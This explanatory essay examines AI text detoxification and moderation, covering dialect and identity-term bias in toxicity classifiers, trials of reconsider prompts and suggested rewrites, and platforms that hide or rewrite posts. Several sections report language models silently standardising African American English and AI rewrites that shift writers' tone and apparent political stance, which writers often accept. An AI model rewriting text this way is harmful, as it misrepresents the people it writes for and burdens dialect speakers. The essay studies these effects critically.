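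Abuse classifiers have shown bias against African American English. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that features of the dialect were correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in the dialect or by self-identified African Americans. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets.

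Comparisons like these are imperfect because researchers often have to guess a tweet's dialect, and tweets in two dialects may also differ in subject or in how much they swear. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), for example, infers dialect with a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and their authors' probable backgrounds. But an experiment by Sap and colleagues supports the view that the labels themselves are biased. Annotators were significantly less likely to call the same tweet offensive when they were told its probable dialect.

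Toxicity ratings also vary with annotators' beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a later study by Sap and colleagues, in which annotators with stronger racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic and African American English as more toxic. A system trained on their ratings could leave attacks on Black people unchanged and rewrite what Black people say.

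Developers can reduce the bias. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to recognise abuse while discouraging it from using signs of African American English. It wrongly flagged substantially fewer tweets in that dialect, with little loss of accuracy. However, this only helps systems that use such a classifier. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a widely used model, toxic-bert, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English. Its average score for "identity hate" was 8.8 times as high, though if both averages are tiny, the difference may affect few messages.

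### Large language models and dialect

A large language model may remove a dialect even without a classifier steering it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models the start of a text and asked which of two continuations fitted better. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". All six favoured standard English overall, even after text in African American English, and double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered the preference most strongly.

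The test involved continuing a text, but the same preference could easily affect a rewrite. A model might rightly remove an insult from an angry message but also correct its grammar. The new version would keep the writer's point but no longer sound like them.

Part of the cause may be how developers train these models. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often give higher scores to text in mainstream English than to text in African American Language, another name for the dialect. Their accuracy in matching human preferences was also about 4% lower on average for text in the dialect.

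### Identity terms, reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse

Classifiers can make similar mistakes about single words. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* explains that a classifier wrongly treats a group's name as a sign of toxicity if the name appears too often in the abusive examples it learns from. A rewriter that relies on the classifier might then change "I'm proud to be a gay man" to "I'm proud to be a man", which removes the point of the sentence.

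Balayn and colleagues identify a related problem in how researchers collect data. Many search for abusive messages by keyword, so classifiers trained on those messages learn to equate abuse with particular words. But how people perceive a message also depends on who wrote it, whom it addresses and the reader's past experiences. A classifier given only the text lacks this information.

Whether a reclaimed slur is abusive depends on who says it, to whom, and why. Some gay people call themselves and their friends "queer" with pride, while others remember it as an insult and still dislike it. Replacing the word in a friendly message between two people who use it of themselves would make the message colder and treat their own name for themselves as an offence. The same word from a stranger who wants to hurt them may well be abuse. Some datasets label harmless uses of slurs separately, but a single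 message often doesn't give a rewriter enough information to distinguish them from abuse.

When victims quote abuse, a rewrite can remove evidence of it. Suppose someone writes "My manager called me Northlander scum in front of the whole team." A system that removes the insult might produce "My manager criticised me in front of the whole team." This reads like a complaint about ordinary criticism, so a colleague or a lawyer would not learn that the manager had attacked the writer's nationality. A better system would recognise the quotation and either leave it unchanged or mask any slur with asterisks, which protects other readers from the word without changing the accusation.

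### The word "you"

Large language models are increasingly used as toxicity classifiers, but they make their own mistakes. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026) compared language models' labels with those of crowd workers on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but labelled it harmless when "they" replaced "you".

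Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar word and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku's greater overall strictness doesn't explain this pattern. On a smaller sample, seven language models were each limited to flagging as many comments as the crowd did, and every model still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more such words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none.

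This would matter a lot for rewriting, because people say "you" when they talk to each other. A second-person word appears in 23% of harmless comments that start a thread and 61% of those at least six replies down. A system that used such a model to find toxic messages would therefore interfere most in long exchanges. It might even flag a civil rewrite such as "This is a bad plan and you are wrong to back it" and replace it with "Some people may disagree with this plan."

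Showing the model more of the conversation can make its errors worse. Haiku overestimates the toxicity of comments that contain "you", so it wrongly found that toxicity rises as a thread gets deeper. This error grew when Yue and Vance also showed it the comment that each reply was answering.

### When anger is part of the message

In the message about the crossing, the resident's anger is information the council needs, because it shows how urgent the danger seems and that the resident holds the council responsible. In a public protest, anger can also show other people that they aren't alone in objecting and encourage them to join. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues warn in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026) that changing the emotional tone of messages could discourage people from mobilising around real grievances.

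Philosophers disagree about the value of anger. In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), Amia Srinivasan argues that anger can be a fitting response to injustice even when it doesn't help the angry person. In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), Martha Nussbaum argues that anger usually includes a wish for payback, which doesn't undo the wrong, but she accepts anger that aims only to prevent the wrong from happening again. On either view, a rewrite could drop "useless idiots" but should keep "fix it now!"

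Some cases are harder because the rude word is itself the accusation. "The minister is a liar" is insulting, but it also claims that the minister deceived people on purpose. "The minister deliberately misled the public" keeps that claim, but a system that scores rewrites by toxicity may well rank "The minister was mistaken" higher, even though it removes the claim.

Supporters of rewriting can reply that a writer who finds the suggested wording too mild may edit it or post the original. This is a good answer when the writer reads the suggestion carefully and is free to refuse it.

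Röttger and colleagues provide evidence that writers often accept an AI's changes to their text. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals, and Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT produced another version of each. The writers had to edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. In 63% of cases, they preferred it to their own paragraph.

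Other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On scales from 0 to 100, writers who used AI seemed 3.7 points less angry, 9.6 points more optimistic and 4.5 points more extreme in their politics. Most writers said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. In follow-up studies, warnings about such effects didn't make writers edit more, and an instruction to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the shift towards extremes.

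The writers were not necessarily all careless, since 52% of those who preferred the AI version said it expressed their opinion better than their own words had. The distortions were also smaller when the model received a complete paragraph, the case closest to detoxification, than when it received only a rating of the proposal. People who post under their own names may check more carefully than people in a study. Still, a writer's approval is weak evidence that a rewrite has kept the original tone.

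Letting writers refuse a rewrite doesn't always protect their meaning. A writer who must either accept the new wording or wait for a moderator isn't really free to refuse, especially during a protest or an emergency. Someone writing in a second language may not notice that the rewrite has turned a demand into a request.

Even if writers can decline suggested rewrites without penalty, the suggestions burden some people more than others. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages in African American English and 5% in standard English. A person who writes 20 harmless messages a week would get two needless suggestions if they write in African American English and one if they write in standard English. Each suggestion implies that the writer was rude, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful.

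If software changes a message after the writer sends it, they have no chance to refuse the change and may never see the new wording.

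## Does asking writers to reconsider, or offering them a rewrite, reduce abuse?

Just before someone posts an abusive message, software can show them a reconsider prompt, which is only a request to review the message, or a suggested rewrite, which offers new wording. For the message about the stupid plan, the suggested rewrite would be "This is a bad plan and you are wrong to back it."

Most of the evidence from real platforms is about prompts that ask writers to reconsider, while the case for text detoxification depends on rewrites. A prompt can't misrepresent the writer, as a rewrite can, but it leaves them to find civil words while they are angry. Results for prompts therefore don't show whether rewrites would work. The main trial of prompts found a small reduction in abuse. In the main trial of suggested rewrites, people accepted most of the suggestions, but their conversations contained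 little abuse to begin with.

### The Twitter trial of reconsider prompts

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) describes a six-week experiment on Twitter (now X) that began on February 26, 2021. When a user tried to send a reply that Twitter's classifier labeled offensive, Twitter held it back and showed it to them again. The user could then send it unchanged, edit it or delete it. Twitter did this only for English replies to other people, and at most twice a day per user.

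The experiment included 219,052 users. When a user first wrote an offensive reply, Twitter randomly assigned them to a group that saw prompts or a control group that never did. Users in the control group sent an average of 6.20 offensive replies during the trial, and those in the prompted group sent 5.80, a reduction of 6.4% (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 9%).

The total number of replies didn't change significantly, so the prompts don't seem to have driven people out of conversations. But the benefit to any one target would be modest. A person who used to receive 100 offensive replies would still receive about 94, if the prompts worked equally well on everyone who wrote to them.

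The effect may be small partly because most offensive replies never triggered a prompt. Users in the control group each sent about two replies that would have triggered one, a third of the offensive replies they sent. The limit of two prompts a day probably explains much of the difference. Prompting people every time might prevent more abuse, or they might start ignoring the prompts sooner.

### What writers did with the prompt

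Writers sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. Katsaros and colleagues then compared the original and final wording of 100 edited replies. Combining the two sets of results gives a rough idea of what happens to 100 prompted replies:

| Outcome | Replies |
|---|---|
| Sent unchanged | 69 |
| Cancelled | 9 |
| Edited and less offensive | 8 |
| Edited but equally offensive | 13 |
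| Edited and more offensive | 1 |

Many of the edits left the abuse in place. In 23% of the edited replies, the writer left the offensive part alone, and in another 18% they disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. Other writers abbreviated the swear word or replaced one insult with another. The paper illustrates the rarest kind of edit with an invented example in which the writer adds that the other person has no friends.

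A less offensive reply can still be offensive. Twitter also had outside annotators judge 1,113 edited replies without seeing the originals. In 34% of cases, most annotators considered the edited reply inoffensive. These replies, about 7% of all prompted replies, came closest to successful detoxification in the trial, because the writer still replied and the abuse was gone. But nobody checked whether the edited replies made the same point as the originals.

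Some of the writers whose edits changed little may have wanted to be civil but couldn't find the words, and a suggested rewrite might have helped them. Writers who typed asterisks to keep the insult probably would not have accepted one.

### Later behaviour

Users were most likely to edit or cancel a reply the first time they saw the prompt. With each further prompt, they became more likely to send the reply unchanged. Katsaros and colleagues therefore recommend varying the wording and design of prompts over time.

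Even so, prompted users also wrote fewer offensive replies later in the trial. The number who wrote a second reply that qualified for a prompt was 4.3% lower than in the control group, and the number who wrote a fifth was 12.9% lower. (The paper's discussion gives the second figure as 20%, but its own counts, 8,232 users against 9,450, work out to 12.9%.)

The published figures allow a rough estimate of where the reduction came from. Prompted users saw an average of 1.94 prompts each. Cancelling 9% of those replies and making about 7% inoffensive would prevent roughly 0.32 offensive replies per user. Prompted users also wrote 0.12 fewer replies that qualified for a prompt. The total is 0.44, close to the measured reduction of 0.40. So about three quarters of the effect seems to have come from writers cancelling or revising replies when prompted, and the rest from changes in what they wrote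 afterwards.

The prompt may also have slightly reduced offensive answers from other people. Of the answers that users outside the trial wrote to these replies, 2.9% were offensive in the prompted group and 3.1% in the control group. This comparison is weaker than the main one because cancelled replies can't receive answers, and the replies that remained in the prompted group may have differed from the control group's in other ways.

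### How reliable is the Twitter result?

Random assignment and the size of the trial make chance a very unlikely explanation for the 6.4%. The measurement is a bigger concern because the classifier that triggered the prompts also counted the offensive replies. A user might discover that "You are an id1ot" doesn't trigger a prompt and write it that way from then on. This would count as an improvement even though the target still receives the insult. The outside annotators' judgments guard against this for edited replies but not for messages that users wrote later.

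Before the trial, annotators checked a sample of 1,929 replies that would have triggered a prompt and judged 95% of them toxic by majority vote. That is good accuracy for this kind of task, but if the remaining 5% were harmless, Twitter interrupted the writers of roughly 10,000 harmless replies during the trial. Given the known biases of toxicity classifiers, speakers of particular dialects probably received more of these needless prompts, but Katsaros and colleagues don't report whether they did.

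All three researchers worked at Twitter at the time, and Twitter paid for the research, so the study should be repeated independently, although they do report unflattering results, such as edits that made replies worse after the prompt. They also didn't ask users how they felt about the prompt. Someone answering an insult might well resent a notice that questioned their reply but not the message that provoked it.

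### Suggested rewrites in conversations about guns

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested suggested rewrites on 1,574 Americans in October 2022. They paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who didn't and had each pair discuss the subject in an online chat. In some chats, chosen at random, one person received suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model.

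The software intercepted that person's first message of more than four words, and then a message in every other turn. It showed three alternatives in random order, and the writer could send one of them, edit any of them or keep the original. For the message "Background checks don't stop criminals", the alternatives might look like this (these examples are invented):

- Restatement repeats the other person's point to show that the writer has understood it: "You want background checks to keep guns away from criminals, but I don't think they do."
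- Validation acknowledges the other person's view without agreeing: "I can see you care a lot about this, but background checks don't stop criminals."
- Politeness softens the wording: "I'm afraid I don't think background checks stop criminals."

Only the third resembles text detoxification. The other two add something the writer hadn't said, although a writer who sends them has at least approved the addition.

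Argyle and colleagues report that GPT-3 made 2,742 suggestions and that writers accepted 1,798, or about two thirds. They also report that writers replaced 899 original messages, exactly half of 1,798. The number of people who received one, two, three or four rounds of suggestions also fits the smaller total better, so the paper's totals may include each suggestion twice. The acceptance rate would be the same either way. Of the accepted suggestions, 40% were polite rewordings, 30% were restatements and 30% were validations.

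### Effects on the conversation and on opinions

After the chat, participants rated how well their partner had understood and respected them. They also answered questions about how willing they were to hear out people who disagreed with them on guns, which Argyle and colleagues call democratic reciprocity. People whose partner had received at least one round of suggestions rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in similar chats without suggestions did. Their democratic reciprocity was 2.5 points higher, and about 6 points higher if the partner had received all four rounds.

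The people who received the suggestions did not rate their conversations significantly higher. This makes sense, because the suggestions were meant to make the other person feel understood. But the recipients' democratic reciprocity rose about as much as their partners' did.

The suggestions did not detectably change participants' opinions about gun laws beyond the small shift that also occurred in ordinary chats. Argyle and colleagues consider this reassuring, since they wanted to improve the conversation without persuading anyone. When they followed up with participants almost three months later, they found no lasting effect on the other measures either.

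The figures for people who received more suggestions warrant some caution because only 44% of participants stayed for all four rounds. Argyle and colleagues compared those who received more suggestions with people who stayed equally long in chats without suggestions, which is fair only if the suggestions didn't influence who left early. Their own checks support that assumption.

To check that the rewrites hadn't changed the subject, the researchers also sorted messages into topics such as "Gun rights and restrictions" before and after rewriting. The share of messages in each topic barely changed. But this test couldn't detect a reversed opinion, because "We need more restrictions" and "We need fewer restrictions" belong to the same topic. The writers' approval is better evidence that they found the rewrites acceptable, though people often approve AI versions that change their tone.

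### Would people accept rewrites of abuse?

The gun study's two-thirds acceptance rate shouldn't be compared directly with the 22% of prompted Twitter replies that writers edited. Participants in the gun study had volunteered for a survey and, according to The Decoder, were paid. They were talking to one stranger in private, with no audience to impress. Accepting a suggestion took one click, whereas Twitter users had to write their own revision.

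The messages were also different, since most were on-topic discussion of gun policy and GPT-3 offered suggestions whatever their tone. One topic that emerged from the sorting was "Positive and polite conversation". Someone who has just called another person an idiot may be less willing to accept a softer version than someone who has written "Background checks don't stop criminals". The study is good evidence that rewrites can make a civil disagreement slightly more pleasant, but weak evidence that they would reduce abuse.

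t'Serstevens, Oschatz and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Civility on Online Social Networks with Large Language Models*, address abuse more directly. They simulate arguments about politics on social media and study whether AI paraphrases can make them less uncivil while preserving the disagreement. They also study people who only read the arguments, a useful addition because most readers of a public quarrel take no part in it. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't help to establish how well the paraphrases work.

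In *Helping or Hindering?*, Park, Park and Jeong compared blocking toxic comments with refining them using AI, as people wrote on a website built for the experiment. Refinement mainly affected the comments' meaning and emotion, which is a concern for text detoxification because it is supposed to preserve meaning.

Help with wording can also make a discussion worse for the people reading it. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had an AI tool that suggested replies, and others had one that gave feedback on drafts. Both tools led people to write longer comments, which attracted more "dislike" reactions. Neither tool led participants to rate the discussion as better or more informative.

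The reply-suggestion tool offered replies that agreed, disagreed or took a neutral position. People chose the agreeing replies 49% of the time and the disagreeing ones 21%. The experiment wasn't about abuse, and it tested new replies rather than rewrites. Still, if a rewriting system offered several versions that conceded different amounts, some writers might choose one that gave up part of their objection.

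None of these experiments compares a prompt with a suggested rewrite on the same abusive messages. A platform could test this by randomly giving the writers of such messages no notice, a prompt alone, or a prompt with a suggested rewrite. People who didn't know which group a message came from would then have to judge its tone and whether it kept the writer's point.

### Talking to people whose comments moderators removed

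Another approach is to talk to people after they post something abusive. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tried this with chatbots in seven large Reddit communities between August 2023 and April 2024. They invited users whose comments the communities had removed and Perspective had scored as toxic. About 12% agreed to take part, giving 893 unpaid participants.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of five chatbots, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In the first phase, the chatbots asked about the removed comment and tried to explain what was wrong with it, sometimes by telling stories or citing the community's rules. Many participants found this condescending. In the second phase, the chatbots asked broader questions, such as what makes an online conversation productive.

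With the broader questions, the share of conversations in which the participant reflected on their own behaviour rose from 12% to 34%, and the share with hostility fell from 29% to 11%. But only 9% of people accepted the new invitation, compared with 20% before, so the two phases may have attracted different kinds of people.

Foote and colleagues then compared each person's comments in the four weeks before and after the removal. They found no significant difference between the chatbot groups and the control groups in average toxicity or in the share of toxic comments. The chatbots also didn't significantly affect how often moderators removed another comment or, in the second phase, how often Reddit suspended the account. Participants who had reflected on their behaviour didn't improve measurably more than those who hadn't.

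This is evidence against a large effect but not against a small one. The Twitter trial had about 245 times as many users, so its margin of error is roughly 16 times narrower, other things being equal. A 6% reduction among Reddit users would probably have gone undetected. The timing also differs, because the chatbot contacted writers after moderators had removed their comments, too late to stop them from posting. The result does show that a thoughtful conversation about abuse is poor evidence that someone will write less of it.

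### The Swedish trial of reminders

Au-Yeung and Liu (2025), in *Timely Feedback and Toxic Communication*, registered a trial of reminders for people who sent toxic messages on an online platform for collaborative software development. Every hour, a classifier looked for toxic messages and GPT-4o checked its findings. The first time someone sent such a message, the researchers randomly assigned them to receive a private reminder, a public reminder in the same discussion, or nothing. The reminder said that the message might seem rude or disrespectful.

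Au-Yeung and Liu planned to recruit up to 500 users per group over eight weeks, ending on December 18, 2025, and to follow each user for six weeks. They wanted to know whether people wrote fewer toxic messages and whether they became more or less active, including how much code they produced. The public reminder might support the target, or it might humiliate the writer into quarrelling further. Au-Yeung and Liu do not appear to have published any results. The registry entry (number 16553) has not been updated since October 2025 and describes the trial as unfinished.

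The tone of feedback seems to affect how much programmers contribute on GitHub, a site where they share and check each other's work. Liu's *Managing by Feedback* (2025) studied code reviews there. Some teams assign reviewers at random, so Liu could compare programmers who happened to get a reviewer with a habit of toxic feedback with those who didn't. In the month after toxic feedback, programmers wrote about 43% less new code for their teams. Respectful criticism had no such effect.

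In Liu's classification, "This is bad code" is criticism, while "What's wrong with you to write such bad code?" is toxic. Text detoxification tries to do almost exactly this, turning the second kind of comment into the first. Reviewers who habitually give toxic feedback may differ from others in more than their wording, so changing the words alone might help less than the 43% suggests. But the result supports the idea that people can accept criticism of their work if it comes without insults.

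### Comments on Naver

*The AI Referee* (Kernell and Noh, 2026) examined more than 39 million comments on Naver News, South Korea's largest online news source, before and after two automated measures against incivility. The share of uncivil comments fell significantly after each measure. The number of comments and commenters fell after the first measure and rose after the second. Incivility fell among all kinds of users, including those who had often been uncivil before.

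The two measures were probably the launch and upgrade of Naver's Cleanbot, which hides abusive comments from readers. The journalist Lee reported in *Naver Uses AI to Analyze Sentence Context and Prevent Malicious Comments* that Cleanbot at first looked for swear words and in June 2020 began to consider the context of a sentence as well. Hiding a comment neither asks its writer to reconsider nor offers new wording, so the study is at most indirect evidence that either reduces abuse. Writers may become more civil because they expect software to hide their insults.

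Other changes at Naver make even that conclusion uncertain. *Closing Pandora's Box on Naver* describes how Naver closed the comment section on entertainment news and made users' comment histories public in 2020, after the suicides of two celebrities. Bu reports in *Negative Comments Violating Naver Regulations Decreased by 63%* that Naver deleted 63.3% fewer malicious comments in June 2020 than at the start of the year. Naver said that the public histories led people to write fewer malicious comments, and that the Cleanbot upgrade and a feature for blocking individual commenters led people to see fewer of them.

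Kernell and Noh compare periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so they can't easily separate the effects of these measures. They also trained their models to imitate the two interventions, so, as in the Twitter trial, a writer who learned to avoid detection could seem more civil without being so. Cleanbot didn't solve Naver's problem with abusive comments either. In 2026, Asia Economy's *Naver to Block Comment Sections on News with Excessive Malicious Comments* reported that the company would switch off comments on articles that attracted too many abusive ones.

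### People in a temper and people who mean to hurt

Katsaros and colleagues designed their prompt for people in a "hot state", who post in anger and regret it later. They expected prompted users to delete fewer tweets, since people often delete what they regret. Deletions didn't fall, averaging about 18 per user in both groups. But this was a poor test, because the prompt prevented only 0.40 offensive replies per user and the standard error of the difference in deletions was 0.41. Even if users would otherwise have deleted all of those replies, the drop in deletions would probably have been too small to detect.

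In the experiment, 63% of users wrote only one reply that qualified for a prompt, and 8% wrote five or more. Both groups cancelled 11% of their replies at the first prompt. This suggests that a prompt can influence some people who often post abuse, at least while it is new to them. But frequency is an imperfect sign of intent, because a person who posts abuse every day may just lose their temper easily, and someone who sends a single message may have planned it to be as cruel as possible.

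The Reddit conversations give a better idea of people's motives. One participant admitted having "said something I shouldn't have". Another enjoyed being able to "vent out vitriol" without consequences. A third said, "I only act toxic to other people acting toxic." The first might have welcomed a prompt or a rewrite, and the second would probably have ignored both. The third had already decided that the other person deserved the insult, so asking them to reconsider may achieve little, but they might accept a rewrite that was still firm.

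Users with a more toxic history also had more hostile conversations with the chatbots. The users most willing to talk about their behaviour therefore often had the least to change, which may be one reason the trial found no effect.

Prompts and suggested rewrites both depend on the writer's cooperation, so they probably work best on people who would rather not be abusive. Someone who wants to frighten a former partner can send the message anyway or disguise the threat. Classmates who taunt someone with a daily "Nice haircut" wouldn't see a prompt, because each message looks civil.

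### Products that offer prompts or rewrites

According to Katsaros and colleagues, platforms including Instagram, Nextdoor, YouTube, Wikipedia, Pinterest and TikTok had adopted or tried reconsider prompts or something similar by 2022, but none had shared detailed findings on how well they worked.

OurFamilyWizard, coParenter and similar apps for separated parents check the tone of a private message before the parent sends it and ask them to reconsider negative language, according to Verdict. This setting may suit prompts, because the parents have to keep dealing with each other and often have a practical question to settle. For example, "You're late again, you useless idiot, when are you bringing her back?" contains a question that the sender needs answered. Verdict calls the method successful but gives no figures.

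Suggested rewrites are less common, and several of the systems are research prototypes. In *ToxiShield*, Anindya, Biswas and colleagues (2026) present a browser extension that detoxifies GitHub comments as people write them. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (2026) describes a system for software forums that explains what is offensive about a comment and offers milder versions beside the original. Writers can still choose the original, but the system then alerts the moderators, and the forum may withhold the comment.

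NewsGenie sells publishers a system called CivilyzeIt. In the United States, it suggests alternatives that a commenter can accept with one click. In the United Kingdom and the European Union, the commenter must either accept the alternative or cancel the comment. NewsGenie links this difference to the UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, although neither law makes rudeness itself illegal.

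There is little public evidence on how writers respond to these products. CivilyzeIt's acceptance rate would mean different things in the US and Europe. Americans can post their original message, so those who accept a rewrite preferred it or at least didn't mind it, whereas Europeans can't post the original and may have accepted the rewrite only because the alternative was saying nothing. The number of people who cancel when they can't post the original would be more useful, because it would show how many opinions the rewrite failed to keep in the discussion.

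## What changes when a platform or a reader's software alters the message?

Once a message is online, software can change it without the writer's permission. Suppose someone sends Sam the message about the stupid plan. If Sam has installed software that softens abuse, Sam reads a civil version and everyone else still sees the original. If the platform changes the message, everyone reads the civil version under the writer's name.

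Sam chose the rewriting software and can switch it off. A platform that rewrites the message makes that choice for the writer and every reader, including Sam, so it needs a much better justification.

### Hiding toxic posts from readers

The best evidence on changing what readers see comes from software that hides toxic posts. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 experiment that recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. For two weeks, the extension only recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks, for about half of them, chosen at random, it also hid posts and comments that a toxicity classifier scored above 0.3. It hid 6.6% of what the platforms tried to show these users and closed most of the gaps, so the change was hard to notice.

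| Platform | Time spent per day | Toxicity of users' own posts and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Down 1.3 minutes (9%) | Down 30% |
| YouTube | Down 0.6 minutes (7%) | No clear change |
| Twitter | No clear change | Down 25% |

Users partly made up for the lost time by spending 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, where the extension hid nothing. They also saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook, so a platform that hid abuse this thoroughly might lose money.

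The drop in users' own toxicity may have happened because people imitate the tone around them. It may also have happened because people who never see an insult can't answer it with another. A rewritten message would still give them something to answer, though perhaps they would answer more calmly.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two much larger trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, that found no such effect. Each trial had 100,000 users. In the stronger one, which began in November 2023, filtering cut views of offensive posts by 95%, but users didn't visit less, post less or write fewer offensive posts and comments.

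But Nextdoor had little to filter. Its members use their real names, and in the group without the filter, only about one post view in 1,700 and one comment view in 400 counted as offensive. The browser extension, by comparison, hid about one item in 15. The trial is good evidence that a light filter has little effect on behaviour, but it doesn't rule out an effect from a heavy one.

### Loneliness and mental health

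In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that hiding toxic posts and comments worsened users' symptoms of anxiety and depression. Their extension hid this content on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, and they analysed 664 users. Symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control groups, or about 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1 point on a 27-point depression scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points.

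One control group had a similar amount of content hidden at random, and its members' symptoms didn't rise. The harm therefore seems to come from losing toxic posts in particular, not from seeing less content. Users with the toxicity filter were no more likely than others to say that their experience of social media had changed.

Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. This figure is less certain because it rests on 342 survey responses, two from each of 171 people. When the researchers added data from an earlier wave of the experiment, the estimate fell to 0.21 but remained statistically significant. They suggest that people learn even from hostile posts what their friends are arguing about. In line with this, the rise in symptoms was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users tend to follow topics more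 than friends.

The filter didn't make the world seem kinder, either. The researchers' closest measure of perceived hostility was how common people thought discrimination was, and this barely changed. Anger also barely changed.

These results need some caution. More than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled are missing from the analysis, although the dropout rate was similar with and without the filter. The 2025 experiment found no effect on well-being, but only 384 of its users answered the final survey, too few to rule one out. Neither experiment focused on people who were being abused, and the 2026 extension did not change direct messages. Someone who receives abuse every day may well be better off not seeing it.

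A gentler method is to move hostile posts further down the feed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* describes a 2024 experiment that did this on X. According to Stanford's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025), people who saw fewer antagonistic posts came to view the opposing party more favourably.

### Would rewriting have the same effects?

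Hiding an abusive message removes its argument along with the insult, while rewriting can keep the argument. If people became lonelier because they lost track of their friends' arguments, rewriting might prevent that. It would not help if they missed the angry tone of the quarrel, because rewriting would remove that too.

Hiding also works on messages that have no harmless version. Detoxify, the classifier in the 2025 experiment, gives "Women are not as smart as men" a score of 0.63, high enough for the extension to hide it. Rewording that sentence would leave the same claim in Sam's feed.

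Few studies have tested rewriting for readers, and none of those below followed people who used it in their own feeds. In *From Notepad AI to Social Media* (2026), one language model rewrote hateful and toxic comments and another identified the emotion in each version. The rewrites often moved from negative emotions to neutral or positive ones, but no readers reported how they felt. Zhihui Liu's doctoral dissertation, *TST-IOC* (2023), added a user study to the automatic tests and concluded that people might prefer rewriting to other ways of handling offensive posts. People who approve of a rewrite in a survey may react differently when software changes their friends' posts for weeks.

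Some tools already rewrite what a reader sees. The Chrome Web Store's *reTone* page describes an extension that summarises Reddit and LinkedIn posts or removes their jargon, more for convenience than civility. In *Politeness Man*, the journalist Gina Chua (2026) describes The Politer, a tool she built with Claude in about an hour. It takes a hostile thread, discards the insults and writes a neutral report of each side's arguments. It reduced one thread of 500 comments to about 500 words.

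The Politer summarises the thread as a whole, so it doesn't attribute new words to any particular person. But it builds the best version of each argument, so a reader could think the commenters argued much better than they did.

A proper trial looks feasible. Researchers could randomly assign readers to see toxic posts unchanged, hidden or rewritten, then compare loneliness and symptoms in the three groups. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Budak, Kamin and Rutherford (2026) persuaded 17,095 people to install an extension that could alter their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week. *Social-Annotate* (2026), which describes another research extension, proposes using a language model on the reader's own computer to rewrite posts.

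### A platform that rewrites for everyone

Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children, began rewriting players' messages in March 2026. It had previously replaced forbidden text with a row of hash marks. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) gives the example of "Hurry tf up!", which might now reach other players as "Hurry up!" The system starts with profanity, and Roblox says its other safety measures still apply to more serious behaviour.

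This Roblox example is about the easiest case for a platform to defend. The message has an obvious civil version, and the alternative was a row of hash marks that a teammate couldn't understand. Roblox also tells everyone in the chat that it has rephrased the message, and it still penalizes a sender who keeps swearing. But the announcement doesn't describe any way to see the original or challenge a bad rewrite.

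### Words the writer did not choose

A platform that silently changes a post misrepresents what its author said. If it turns "This is a stupid plan" into "This is an interesting plan", colleagues may hold the writer to an opinion they never had. Even a rewrite that preserves the writer's opinion misleads people about their character. Someone deciding whether to hire, date or vote for the writer might want to know how they talk to people who disagree with them.

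A label such as "The platform changed the wording of this post" corrects the belief that the writer chose those words. Readers still don't know what the writer did say, and some will imagine something worse than the original. A link to the original solves this for readers who click it.

Consent works better, provided the writer approves the actual wording. A clause in the terms of service allows the platform to make changes the writer has never seen, so it isn't evidence that any particular rewrite is right. An appeal lets the writer correct a mistake, but often too late. On Roblox, for example, the game may be over before anyone reviews the message.

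A platform that softens an insult without telling the writer also misses a chance to discourage them from sending more. Grüning and Katsaros cite a study of Facebook in which people became less likely to post similar comments after the platform removed theirs and notified them. Filtering comments without telling the people who wrote them had no significant effect.

### Threats the target never sees

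If a platform rewrites a threat to break someone's arm as "Please stop talking", the target has no reason to avoid the sender, tell a friend or call the police. Getting the sender's consent doesn't solve this, because someone who makes threats may be happy for the platform to disguise them.

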